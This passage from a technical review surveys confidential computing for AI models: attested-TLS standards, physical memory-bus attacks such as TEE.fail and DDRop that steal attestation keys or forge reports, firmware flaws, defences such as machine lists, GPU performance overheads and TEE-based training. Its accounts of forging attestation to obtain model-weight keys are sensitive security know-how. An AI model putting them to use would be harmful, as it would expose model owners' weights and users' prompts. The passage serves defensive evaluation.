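The dispute over standards began before the CVE. The IETF's TLS working group was asked to adopt an earlier draft whose main purpose was confidential computing. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) reported that version 8 of the draft broke server authentication, and proposed attestation after the handshake instead. The draft was withdrawn on 23 July 2026.

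The work has since moved to SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), a separate IETF group. SEAT's charter includes formal analysis, which Sardar describes as a first for an IETF group. Formal analysis is useful here because the relay problem remained even after two security firms examined Private Processing at length.

Three proposals are under discussion. The *expat* proposal uses attestation after the handshake, while *early-attestation* and *FACTS* use it both during and after. Sardar and colleagues say that the latter two remain open to relay attacks. They also ask what attestation during the handshake adds if attestation afterwards is necessary anyway, and argue that the extra complexity is itself a risk.

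Sardar and four of the five people who wrote *early-attestation* also wrote a 2025 paper together on combining TLS with attestation, and he now cites that paper against their draft. Sardar and colleagues say that several participants in the IETF's discussions have independently reproduced the results, but their own document is an individual draft and does not represent the IETF group's view.

As of September 2026, no IETF working group had adopted any of the three proposals, so a company building a service now has no finished standard to follow. It can still keep the ordinary certificate, request evidence tied to the completed session before sending any prompt, and check the server's chip against a list of expected machines.

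## TEE.fail and attackers with physical access

Diversion attacks on attested TLS require an attestation key stolen from a genuine chip. In October 2025, researchers led by teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University stole such a key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Many projects that rely on TEEs had argued that this would take costly equipment and a controlled laboratory. The attack, TEE.fail, records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory modules. It works because of a compromise that chip manufacturers made so that they could encrypt the very large memories of servers.

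### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's first SGX processors were for personal computers and protected only a small part of the memory. Designs of this kind, as *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes them, keep a version number for every 64-byte block. The number changes with each write and goes into the encryption:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address, version)

The symbol ⊕ denotes bitwise XOR. Because the version changes, writing the same data twice gives two different ciphertexts. The version numbers also help provide freshness, the assurance that the processor is reading the latest data and not an old copy that someone has put back.

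This is hard to extend to a server. Each version number takes 8 bytes, so a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes for version numbers alone. They have to be stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could tamper with them too, so the processor protects them with a tree of further counters and keeps only the top of the tree on the chip. In Intel's design, each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte takes four more levels, and each level can add another memory access.

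*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that Intel dropped the integrity tree on its servers because encryption without it adds only a small delay to each memory access. TDX, AMD's SEV and the server version of SGX all use AES-XTS, a method originally designed for disks. Its ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the address, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

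Suppose a program in a confidential VM decides whether to accept each request and stores each decision at the same address. In this toy example, two characters stand for each ciphertext.

| Request | Decision | Ciphertext under AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5F | 5F |
| 2 | No | 5F | 0B |
| 3 | Yes | C8 | 72 |
| 4 | No | 5F | D4 |

An attacker who taps the memory sees only ciphertext. Under AES-XTS, he can still tell that decisions 1, 2 and 4 were the same and that decision 3 was different. If he sent request 1 himself and was refused, he knows that 5F means "no" at this address and can read the other decisions without the key. "No" has a different ciphertext at every other address, so he has to start again for each one. Version numbers prevent him from learning any of this.

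This only works well for values with few possibilities. AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough to hold eight 16-bit weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because programs often process them in small portions. Weights are still not entirely safe. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used ciphertext patterns to extract a model's weights.

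The manufacturers have made it harder for software to collect ciphertext. Intel's servers return a fixed value when ordinary software reads a protected address, and AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor. Neither measure stops a probe on the wires from collecting it. Johnson and colleagues did not claim to protect integrity or freshness against hardware attacks, and they claimed to protect confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and cannot watch it change.

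### What TEE.fail established

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they tapped DDR5, the current type of server memory, on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory tap at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Intel's statement on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

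On an Intel machine, the researchers recovered a Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies one such key for each server, which uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign reports. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign TDX or SGX reports for software that was not running in a TEE. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the theft did not depend on a missing security update.

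They then attacked dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running containers in TDX confidential VMs. By combining a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, they got two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. As in OpenPcc, only the software in the confidential VM linked the two reports. The forged TDX report removed any assurance that this software was running, so the researchers did not have to break the GPU's key or its firewall.

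The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding switched on. The code was written to take the same time whatever the key, which protects against timing attacks but not against attackers who can compare ciphertexts.

Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough, because an attacker can also extract an application's own keys. On Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, TEE.fail extracted a Diffie–Hellman key from an SGX enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. OpenPcc's inference node uses the same kind of key to agree on session keys with users. An attacker who recovered that key could read users' prompts even if every attestation report was genuine. Whether an attacker could recover it depends on how the node's encryption library handles the key.

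TEE.fail followed two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by many of the same researchers, came out in September 2025 and also used a passive tap. It extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain on TEEs. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was an active attack. According to Intel, the attack's device made two addresses refer to the same memory, which gave the attacker read and write access to SGX-protected data.

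### Feeding the processor old data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that exploits the missing freshness, using a small board that makes selected writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor uses outdated data without detecting the error. The parts cost $159. An attacker needs brief physical access once, to install the board, and can do the rest in software. The board runs at full speed, unlike earlier DDR5 taps, which were easier to detect because they were bulky and slowed the memory down.

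On Intel TDX, the researchers switched another customer's confidential VM into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt. The host could then read the VM's memory and restore the original settings, and the VM's attestation status did not change.

They also started a VM of their own and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A KMS that accepted the report would release the data key for a model's weights, even though the attacker had not stolen an attestation key. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

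### How one stolen key reaches other people's data

Suppose a model owner runs its model only in one well-guarded cloud, but its KMS releases the data key to any genuine TDX machine with the approved measurement. An attacker gets a copy of the encrypted weights, buys a used server and extracts the server's certification key at home. He then forges a report with the approved measurement and his own public key, and signs it. The signature leads back to Intel and the measurement matches, so the KMS encrypts the data key for him. If the policy also requires a GPU, he adds a genuine report from one. The cloud's physical security can't prevent this attack because the attacker's server is outside the cloud and the model owner has never used it.

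Prompts are somewhat harder to steal this way because the attacker also has to divert users' traffic to his machine.

If someone discovers the theft, Intel can revoke the certificate for that key. Verifiers with the new revocation list will then reject reports signed with the key. The theft is hard to discover because the forged reports pass every check. But each forged report carries the stolen certificate, so if the KMS logs the identity of each machine, investigators can search the logs for signs of the theft.

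Revocation cannot recover a data key that the KMS has released or prompts that an attacker has read. It also leaves the same weakness in every other server of that type, and the attacker can buy another one. To exclude every vulnerable server, Intel would have to revoke all its current server processors, which would also shut down honest operators.

A server owner who suspects tampering can factory-reset the server, which gives it new keys and a new identity. The reset only helps if the owner has already removed the tap, because otherwise the attacker can steal the new keys too.

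Johnson and colleagues disclose that, to issue its certificates, Intel stores a copy of the secret from which each processor derives its certification key. Someone who obtained these copies, by theft or by court order, could forge reports without touching a server. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD both keep such secrets, and argues that a government could defeat TEEs completely by compelling both the manufacturer and the cloud provider. The suspicion is correct for Intel's attestation secrets, but these are used to prove a machine's identity, and Johnson and colleagues do not suggest that Intel could use them to decrypt a running VM's memory.

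### Out of scope

Intel did not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a public vulnerability number because, it said, AES-XTS was never meant to stop such attacks. It said TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same reason after DDRop.

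Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, similarly writes that TEEs are attractive because they separate the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who could get the brief physical access their attack requires, including data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and officials with a legal order.

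The manufacturers documented the exclusion, and Intel did so years before these attacks. But customers who read only that confidential computing protects data "even from the cloud provider" could easily have missed it. After TEE.fail, it is more accurate to say that confidential computing protects data from the provider's software and from administrators without physical access to the machine.

The Ritual engineer quotes a more modest justification from Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware attestation at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks confidential computing is worth having because it makes it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data, and that removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong goal. Her justification seems sensible for a large cloud provider, which would lose a lot of business if one employee revealed a forced disclosure. It is less reassuring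 for a model owner whose weights run on a customer's premises.

### Flaws that an update can repair

Manufacturers can often fix the flaw behind a software attack on a TEE through trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The manufacturer releases firmware or microcode with a higher version number, and operators install it. The new version appears in the attestation evidence, where remote parties can verify it. On Intel's processors, the certification key also depends on the version. Verifiers then raise the minimum version they accept, so a host that keeps the flawed firmware no longer receives any keys.

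Fabricked, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploited a serious flaw of this kind. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. A malicious host could change the routing inside the chip so that this table never reached memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the server still showed SEV-SNP as active, while the host could read confidential VMs and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. The researchers told AMD in August 2025 and published in April 2026, and AMD's advisory lists firmware updates.

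StackWarp affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center found that a hypervisor could shift the stack pointer inside a confidential VM. The stack pointer marks a program's current position in its working memory. By shifting it, the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers went public, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The attack needs hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, so operators can also turn hyperthreading off for their most sensitive VMs.

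An update may leave related flaws unfixed. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software attack on the routing inside AMD's chips. It sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, and again lets the host read confidential VMs and forge reports.

TCB recovery also depends on verifiers rejecting outdated processors, and OpenPcc's client does not reject them. Even a verifier that did would not stop TEE.fail, because the attack works on fully updated machines. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in its current processors.

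### Guarded sites, proof of location and lists of machines

The simplest defence is to keep attackers away from the server, and RAND's two highest security levels already require physical protection for TEEs. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Getting bulky recording equipment past these controls would probably take several people, any of whom might reveal the plan. DDRop makes an insider's task easier, since a technician could install a small board during an ordinary repair. Guards also cannot stop tampering before the server arrives. Operators should therefore inspect memory modules on delivery and after maintenance.

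A remote model owner cannot tell from standard TDX evidence whether a machine is in a guarded building. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it at home and produce a report that appears to come from Google's cloud. At the time of the assessment, Google did not sign a statement identifying its TDX machines, although it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure already included its own certificate.

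Intel's remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, specifies the format. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the endorsement. An attacker with a key from a server he bought would fail the check, because no cloud provider has endorsed his machine. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements.

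The endorsement identifies the machine's owner but not its location, so the model owner still has to trust the company that owns the machine to guard it. The draft also has no way to revoke a single endorsement before it expires, and Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud provider sold a server after three years without resetting it, the buyer could steal its key and impersonate the provider for the remaining two. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, and shorter lifetimes would limit the damage if someone forgot to do it.

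*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the confidential VM's attestation with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module. A verifier can then check that both came from the same physical machine and that the machine belongs to the cloud provider. The implementation uses Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. As with Apple's two roots of trust, an attacker would have to compromise a second component.

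An alliance also called Proof of Cloud has people verify in person that a provider controls a given processor. This method was the only one of the alliance's three planned levels in operation when the Ritual engineer wrote, and it is hard to extend to thousands of machines.

Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users list the individual processors they trust and refuse to send secrets to any others. Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware is such a list. A model owner with a few hundred servers could add their identifiers to its KMS policy today, which would stop the attacker with the used server in the example above. Since the attacks, blockchain networks that had admitted anyone with a valid report have moved toward such lists. A list does not help if someone taps a listed server, so those servers also need physical security.

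### Memory encryption with freshness

Recent Xeon processors have an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode that detects some tampering with encrypted memory. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop DDRop from corrupting another customer's VM, but would not stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own VM. Operators still have good reason to turn it on to protect the VMs they host. It does much less for the model owner, whose KMS could still release keys to a rogue VM with a forged measurement.

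Restoring freshness requires new hardware. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes splitting data into cryptographic shares and storing them in different places, and reports about 10 per cent lower performance than AES-XTS. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes adding cryptographic circuits to the memory module, which would have its own keys and prove its identity to the processor. This would require cooperation from memory module makers as well as from Intel and AMD.

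Freshness checks alone would stop DDRop but not necessarily TEE.fail, which relies on repeated ciphertext. A complete fix has to detect old data and encrypt equal data differently each time, as the first SGX processors did for their much smaller memories. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this at server scale needs further research, and they expect taps on the memory bus to remain a practical attack for the foreseeable future.

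## What protection costs in inference on Blackwell GPUs

How much confidential mode slows a GPU depends heavily on the software running on it. On NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, it can reduce the number of tokens a server generates per second by less than 1 per cent or by almost 40 per cent. Both figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 study by three people at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They assumed that the protection works and measured only how much it slows inference.

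### Paired runs on one server

The researchers used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. They ran each test twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, once in an ordinary virtual machine with the GPUs' confidential mode off and once in a TDX confidential VM with the mode on. The difference therefore includes the overhead of protecting both the CPU and the GPUs, but not the overhead of using a virtual machine. They rebooted between runs because an earlier test can leave a confidential GPU in a state that slows the next test. One early run without a reboot showed a loss of 16 per cent on a workload whose true loss is 2 per cent.

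| GPUs | Model | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Patched SGLang | About 3% |
| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang, full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| 1 | Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights | Stock SGLang, overlap off | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | Stock SGLang, overlap on | 34 to 39% |

SGLang is an open-source inference program, like vLLM. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command. Without one, the CPU sends each operation separately, which is called eager mode.

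The results for four and eight GPUs are the best supported because they are medians of five runs. The server handled 32 requests at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. Single runs of the same eight-GPU test gave losses of 1.1 and 4.8 per cent, so small differences elsewhere in the study are unreliable, as most of them come from single runs. NVIDIA found losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300, also with patched software.

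The loss of under 1 per cent applies to 256-token answers. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent. The researchers present the under 1 per cent result as what the 35–39 per cent loss becomes once the software is fixed, but the smaller loss comes from a 72-billion-weight model and the larger from an 8-billion-weight one. The larger model takes longer over each token, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. The patches still clearly help, since they cut the time per token on an unnamed model from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

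The paper is also inconsistent about the 35–39 per cent runs. Its summary describes them as eager mode, but a later table lists them as using graphs to generate tokens. The paper's explanation of the loss does not depend on which is right.

### How a tiny copy can stall the GPU

After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the CPU. Stock SGLang runs this copy in the background while it prepares the next step, which is the "overlap" in the table. In confidential mode, the copy has to go through the staging buffer, and the program cannot continue until it finishes, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 requests in progress, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Nemotron lost little because its design prevents this overlap anyway.

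The main patch moves the copy to a separate thread, so only that thread waits. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tried a simpler remedy for vLLM on a B300, switching the overlap off with one command-line option. This raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 without protection, and so recovered 57 per cent of the loss. They also wrote a 30-line patch that uses a separate thread, and claim that it recovers up to 92 per cent of the loss. In their figures, however, it reached 92 per cent of the unprotected speed, which closes only about half of the gap.

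### A charge for every command

The CPU directs the GPU by sending it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* puts the time per command at 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of 12.25. Waiting for the GPU to finish costs almost nothing extra. The researchers therefore propose a simple formula:

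extra time per step = number of commands × about 12 microseconds.

They tested this idea with a probe, a small program that imitates a model generating one token for each of eight prompts. The probe has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one more at the end, which makes 181 commands per step. The formula predicts

181 × 12.25 µs = 2,217 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

In eager mode, the measured time per step rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The formula accounts for 2.2 milliseconds of this and leaves 1.5 milliseconds, or 40 per cent, unexplained. If anything, the unexplained part is larger, because a CPU can usually send new commands while the GPU is still working on old ones, which should hide some of the 2.2 milliseconds.

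The researchers attribute the whole slowdown to the 12-microsecond delay per command, but that delay explains only part of it, and they don't account for the rest. They do warn that 12 microseconds should be treated as a minimum, because a command took about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in one protected group. A delay of 20.5 microseconds per command would explain the probe's result. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured 18.6 extra microseconds per command on a B300, which would explain most of it. The most likely explanation is that 12.25 microseconds is too low for the commands in the probe, but nobody has shown this directly.

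Capturing the whole step in one CUDA graph removes nearly all of the remaining overhead. The CPU records the 181 operations once and then replays them with a single command, so the added delay occurs only once per step. With the graph, a step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, a ratio of 1.04, compared with 2.41 in eager mode. The GPU still did the same arithmetic and sent back the same result, so neither the arithmetic nor the return of the result can account for the 1.5 milliseconds that the graph removed.

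Real inference programs rarely capture a whole step. The version of vLLM in the study split its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. According to the researchers, this left about 185 commands per step. With Qwen3.5-9B, throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, which added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. The researchers divide this by 12 microseconds per command, get roughly 185 and conclude that the formula predicted the loss exactly. This is weak confirmation because they do not show a separate count of the commands, and the same formula failed to account for 40 per cent of the slowdown in their probe.

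Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, give a different explanation for vLLM's loss. They traced almost all of it to small copies from the CPU to the GPU. In one test, 1,138 such copies each took 44 times as long as usual, and together they accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They also found that eager mode slowed protected and unprotected runs equally, which would mean that launching operations is not the problem. Verma and Drean, of the confidential AI company Tinfoil, found instead that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the loss. The three teams used different GPUs, models and software versions, so each may be right about its own system. In every case the slowdown came from the number of crossings between CPU and GPU, and the amount of data mattered little.

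### A charge for traffic between GPUs

When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption also slows the traffic between them. In the B200 tests, Blackwell's NVLink encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 per cent. For operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, the researchers report a loss of about 10 per cent, although their listed speeds fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of about 16 per cent.

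Verma and Drean's measurements suggest that protection adds a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds to even small exchanges between GPUs, on top of the delay that grows with the amount of data. The B200 results fit this, since the time for a small transfer rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption can't be the main cause of the fixed delay, because Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink. A designer should therefore reduce the number of exchanges between GPUs as well as their size.

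### Why earlier studies found other percentages

Most earlier benchmarks used Hopper GPUs. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested single GPUs with models of three sizes. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested one H100 as it switched between three models. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the H100 with newer software. *Confidential LLM Inference* covers CPUs as well as GPUs.

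| Study | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200, 8 to 70 billion weights | From about 0 to 9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, Llama2 7B | 4 to 8% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One CPU, TDX or SGX, Llama2 7B | 5 to 11% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, switching between models | 31 to 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, 7 and 30 billion weights | 15 and 17% |

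Some of the spread comes from how the researchers calculated their percentages. Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the slower speed to get 17.7 and 21.1 per cent. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported that unprotected throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher. The table converts both sets of figures to percentage losses from the unprotected speed.

CPUs lose time because they have to decrypt the weights each time they read them from main memory, whereas a GPU reads its own memory at almost full speed. The CPU study also compared TDX with running the model without a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX's overhead was only 3 to 7 per cent. Spreading the model over two CPUs raised the overhead to between 12 and 24 per cent, because the link between the processors is encrypted and TDX placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

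A fixed overhead also takes up a larger share of the runtime on a faster GPU, because everything else takes less time. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software and model lost about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300. Blackwell's worst results therefore don't show that its protection is less efficient than Hopper's, and a small percentage loss on an H100 is weak evidence of how stock software will run on a B300.

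### Batch size and answer length

Large batches help a single GPU because more requests share the delay that protection adds to each command. The B200 researchers estimate that the extra 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened vLLM's step by half at a batch size of eight, would add about 15 per cent at production batch sizes. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern in stock vLLM, where protection more than doubled the wait between tokens at low load but lengthened it by about 30 per cent at high load. Larger batches do not fix the stalled copy in stock SGLang, whose loss in the B200 tests rose from 34.4 per cent with 16 simultaneous requests to 38.9 per cent with 64.

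On eight GPUs with patched software, the pattern was reversed. The loss was too small to measure with up to eight requests at once, and rose to 5.4 per cent with 64 or more, as the GPUs exchanged more data. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss fell from 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers to about 1 per cent for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange large intermediate results while they process the prompt and much smaller ones as they generate each token. The loss should therefore be larger for a service that condenses long documents into a few lines than for one that writes long reports.

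Operators also need spare capacity, because a protected server can reach its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-weight model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and at about 40 without. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point. For a small model with little traffic, a CPU may be cheaper than a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* estimates that renting a confidential H100 to run Llama2 7B costs up to twice as much per token as renting a CPU with TDX, and that the difference disappears at a batch size of 128.

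### How to divide a model between GPUs

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and combine their results before the next one. Using more GPUs creates more encrypted traffic, so the B200 study recommends using no more than the model needs. With protection on and 32 requests, MiniMax-M2.7 generated about 2,420 tokens per second on four GPUs and 2,500 on eight. Two four-GPU copies could therefore serve 64 requests at about 4,840 tokens per second if they did not slow each other down, whereas one eight-GPU copy generated 3,943 tokens per second at that load. However, each four-GPU copy would have less memory left for its users' KV caches.

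The researchers also recommend giving each GPU its own requests, or its own parts of the model, so that the GPUs do not have to combine results in every attention layer. With 32,000-token prompts and short answers, a model divided this way lost 1.9 per cent, while one that used tensor parallelism lost 14.5 per cent. The two models were different and ran on different numbers of GPUs, so the comparison is better evidence that the advice helps than of how much it helps.

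Using several GPUs also weakens security. On the B300, host software decides how NVLink routes traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can't yet check this software or its routing tables through attestation.

### Loading a model

Slow transfers from the CPU matter a great deal when a server starts or changes models, but little once the weights are in GPU memory. In the B200 tests, encrypted transfers reached about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, and adding CPU threads made them slower. If eight GPUs loaded a terabyte of weights in parallel at this rate, the transfer alone would take about 12.5 seconds.

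Ordinary software can be much slower than that. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several independent connections to the GPU in advance and using them in parallel. Protection was on in both cases, so the 34-fold difference comes from the loader.

Slow loading also explains the large losses that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured. Their H100 processed requests equally fast in both modes but took much longer to switch models in confidential mode. A confidential service should therefore give each popular model its own GPUs and avoid loading models on demand. KV caches that a server moves to CPU memory to save space have the same problem. On the B300, restoring them raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, until Yin and Wang switched off the overlap.

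### Working without profilers

To speed up a model, engineers normally measure how long each GPU operation takes. Confidential mode disables these measurements because precise timings could reveal secrets. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, stops recording GPU activity, and the usual timing functions can return negative numbers.

Many inference programs include an autotuner, which times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest. If the timings are meaningless, the autotuner may pick a slow version, making the model itself slower. The patched software uses a GPU clock that still works.

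In the B200 study, timing individual commands required switching the GPU to debug mode. That mode slows the GPU, and a careful verifier will reject a GPU running in it. On a live service, operators can still profile the CPU and measure total throughput. They can also profile the GPU with protection off, but that profile won't show the delays that protection causes. To find those delays, operators need a separate test server with no real prompts or valuable weights on it.

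### Costs that nobody has measured on the B200

The B200 study leaves out attestation and the time a confidential VM takes to start. OpenPcc needed about two seconds to collect and verify the attestation evidence for one H100, but that does not show how long eight GPUs would take. An operator who adds servers when traffic rises needs to know the total time from starting the VM to the first answer, including key release and decrypting the weights.

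Traffic between servers could be the largest unknown. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Some large services process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to send the KV cache from the first group to the second. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. The KV cache for an 8,192-token prompt to Llama-3 8B is about 1.07 gigabytes, so sending it would take 0.36 seconds instead of 0.03.

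## Training inside trusted execution environments

Training changes a model's weights at every step, often on thousands of machines for weeks or months, whereas serving leaves them unchanged. TEEs can protect training too, but the public examples so far are small. Google uses TEEs in production to train keyboard models with up to 10 million weights each. No developer has publicly documented pretraining a frontier-scale language model inside TEEs.

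### What training adds to the problem

In each training step, the machines run examples through the model and compute gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each weight. They then combine their gradients and update the weights. Gradients can reveal the examples they were computed from, so traffic between training machines needs as much protection as the training data. Google's earlier keyboard system, for example, left the text on users' phones and collected only gradients, but still needed cryptography to hide each phone's gradients from the server.

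The machines also have to verify one another before they join the same training group. In the simplest form of distributed training, every GPU holds a full copy of the weights, so an attacker who gets one impostor machine into a group of thousands gets the whole model.

The data may have several owners, such as hospitals that want a joint model but can't share their records with one another. Each owner has to be sure that the program will not reveal its data to the other owners or to whoever runs the training.

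A long training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of its full state that it can resume from after a crash. These checkpoints contain the weights and may stay in storage long after the run ends.

The hardest problem may be protecting the weights from the researchers who write the training code. They change that code constantly, and it works directly on the weights, so a laboratory that fears theft by its own staff still has to run programs those staff wrote. Anthropic's inference design, by contrast, keeps the software that handles plaintext weights small, so engineers rarely need to change it.

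### A design in seven steps

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's keyboard system. It is a form of federated learning, in which many devices or organisations contribute to one model without giving its operator readable data. Phones encrypt and upload examples of what their users typed, and confidential VMs on AMD or Intel processors train the model on them. The system has no GPUs yet, so a design for large language models has to extend it.

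| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. Approve the training code | Google's system |
| 2. Attest each worker before it joins | Google's system for CPUs, *EnclaveX* for a VM with a GPU; a certificate for each run is inferred |
| 3. Release the dataset keys | Google's system; separate approval by several owners is inferred |
| 4. Exchange gradients over encrypted channels | Google's system between CPUs, NVIDIA's B200 within one server; inferred between GPU servers |
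| 5. Encrypt checkpoints and block rollback | Google's system; rules for new code versions are inferred |
| 6. Replace a failed worker | Inferred; Google describes only the restart of the coordinating TEE |
| 7. Hand the weights to inference | Inferred from the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic |

### Approving code that keeps changing

Google's access policy contains the full text of the Python training program and the measurements of the software that runs it. The hardware attests to that software, which runs only the program in the policy. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, and a phone checks the log before it encrypts its data under the policy.

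Engineers can therefore write a new program without rebuilding the measured software, but the new program can't read data that phones uploaded earlier unless the old policy listed that program. Settings are easier to change because the operator can supply them while the program runs. Reviewers have to check how the program uses them, since a program that ran a setting as code would let the operator run anything.

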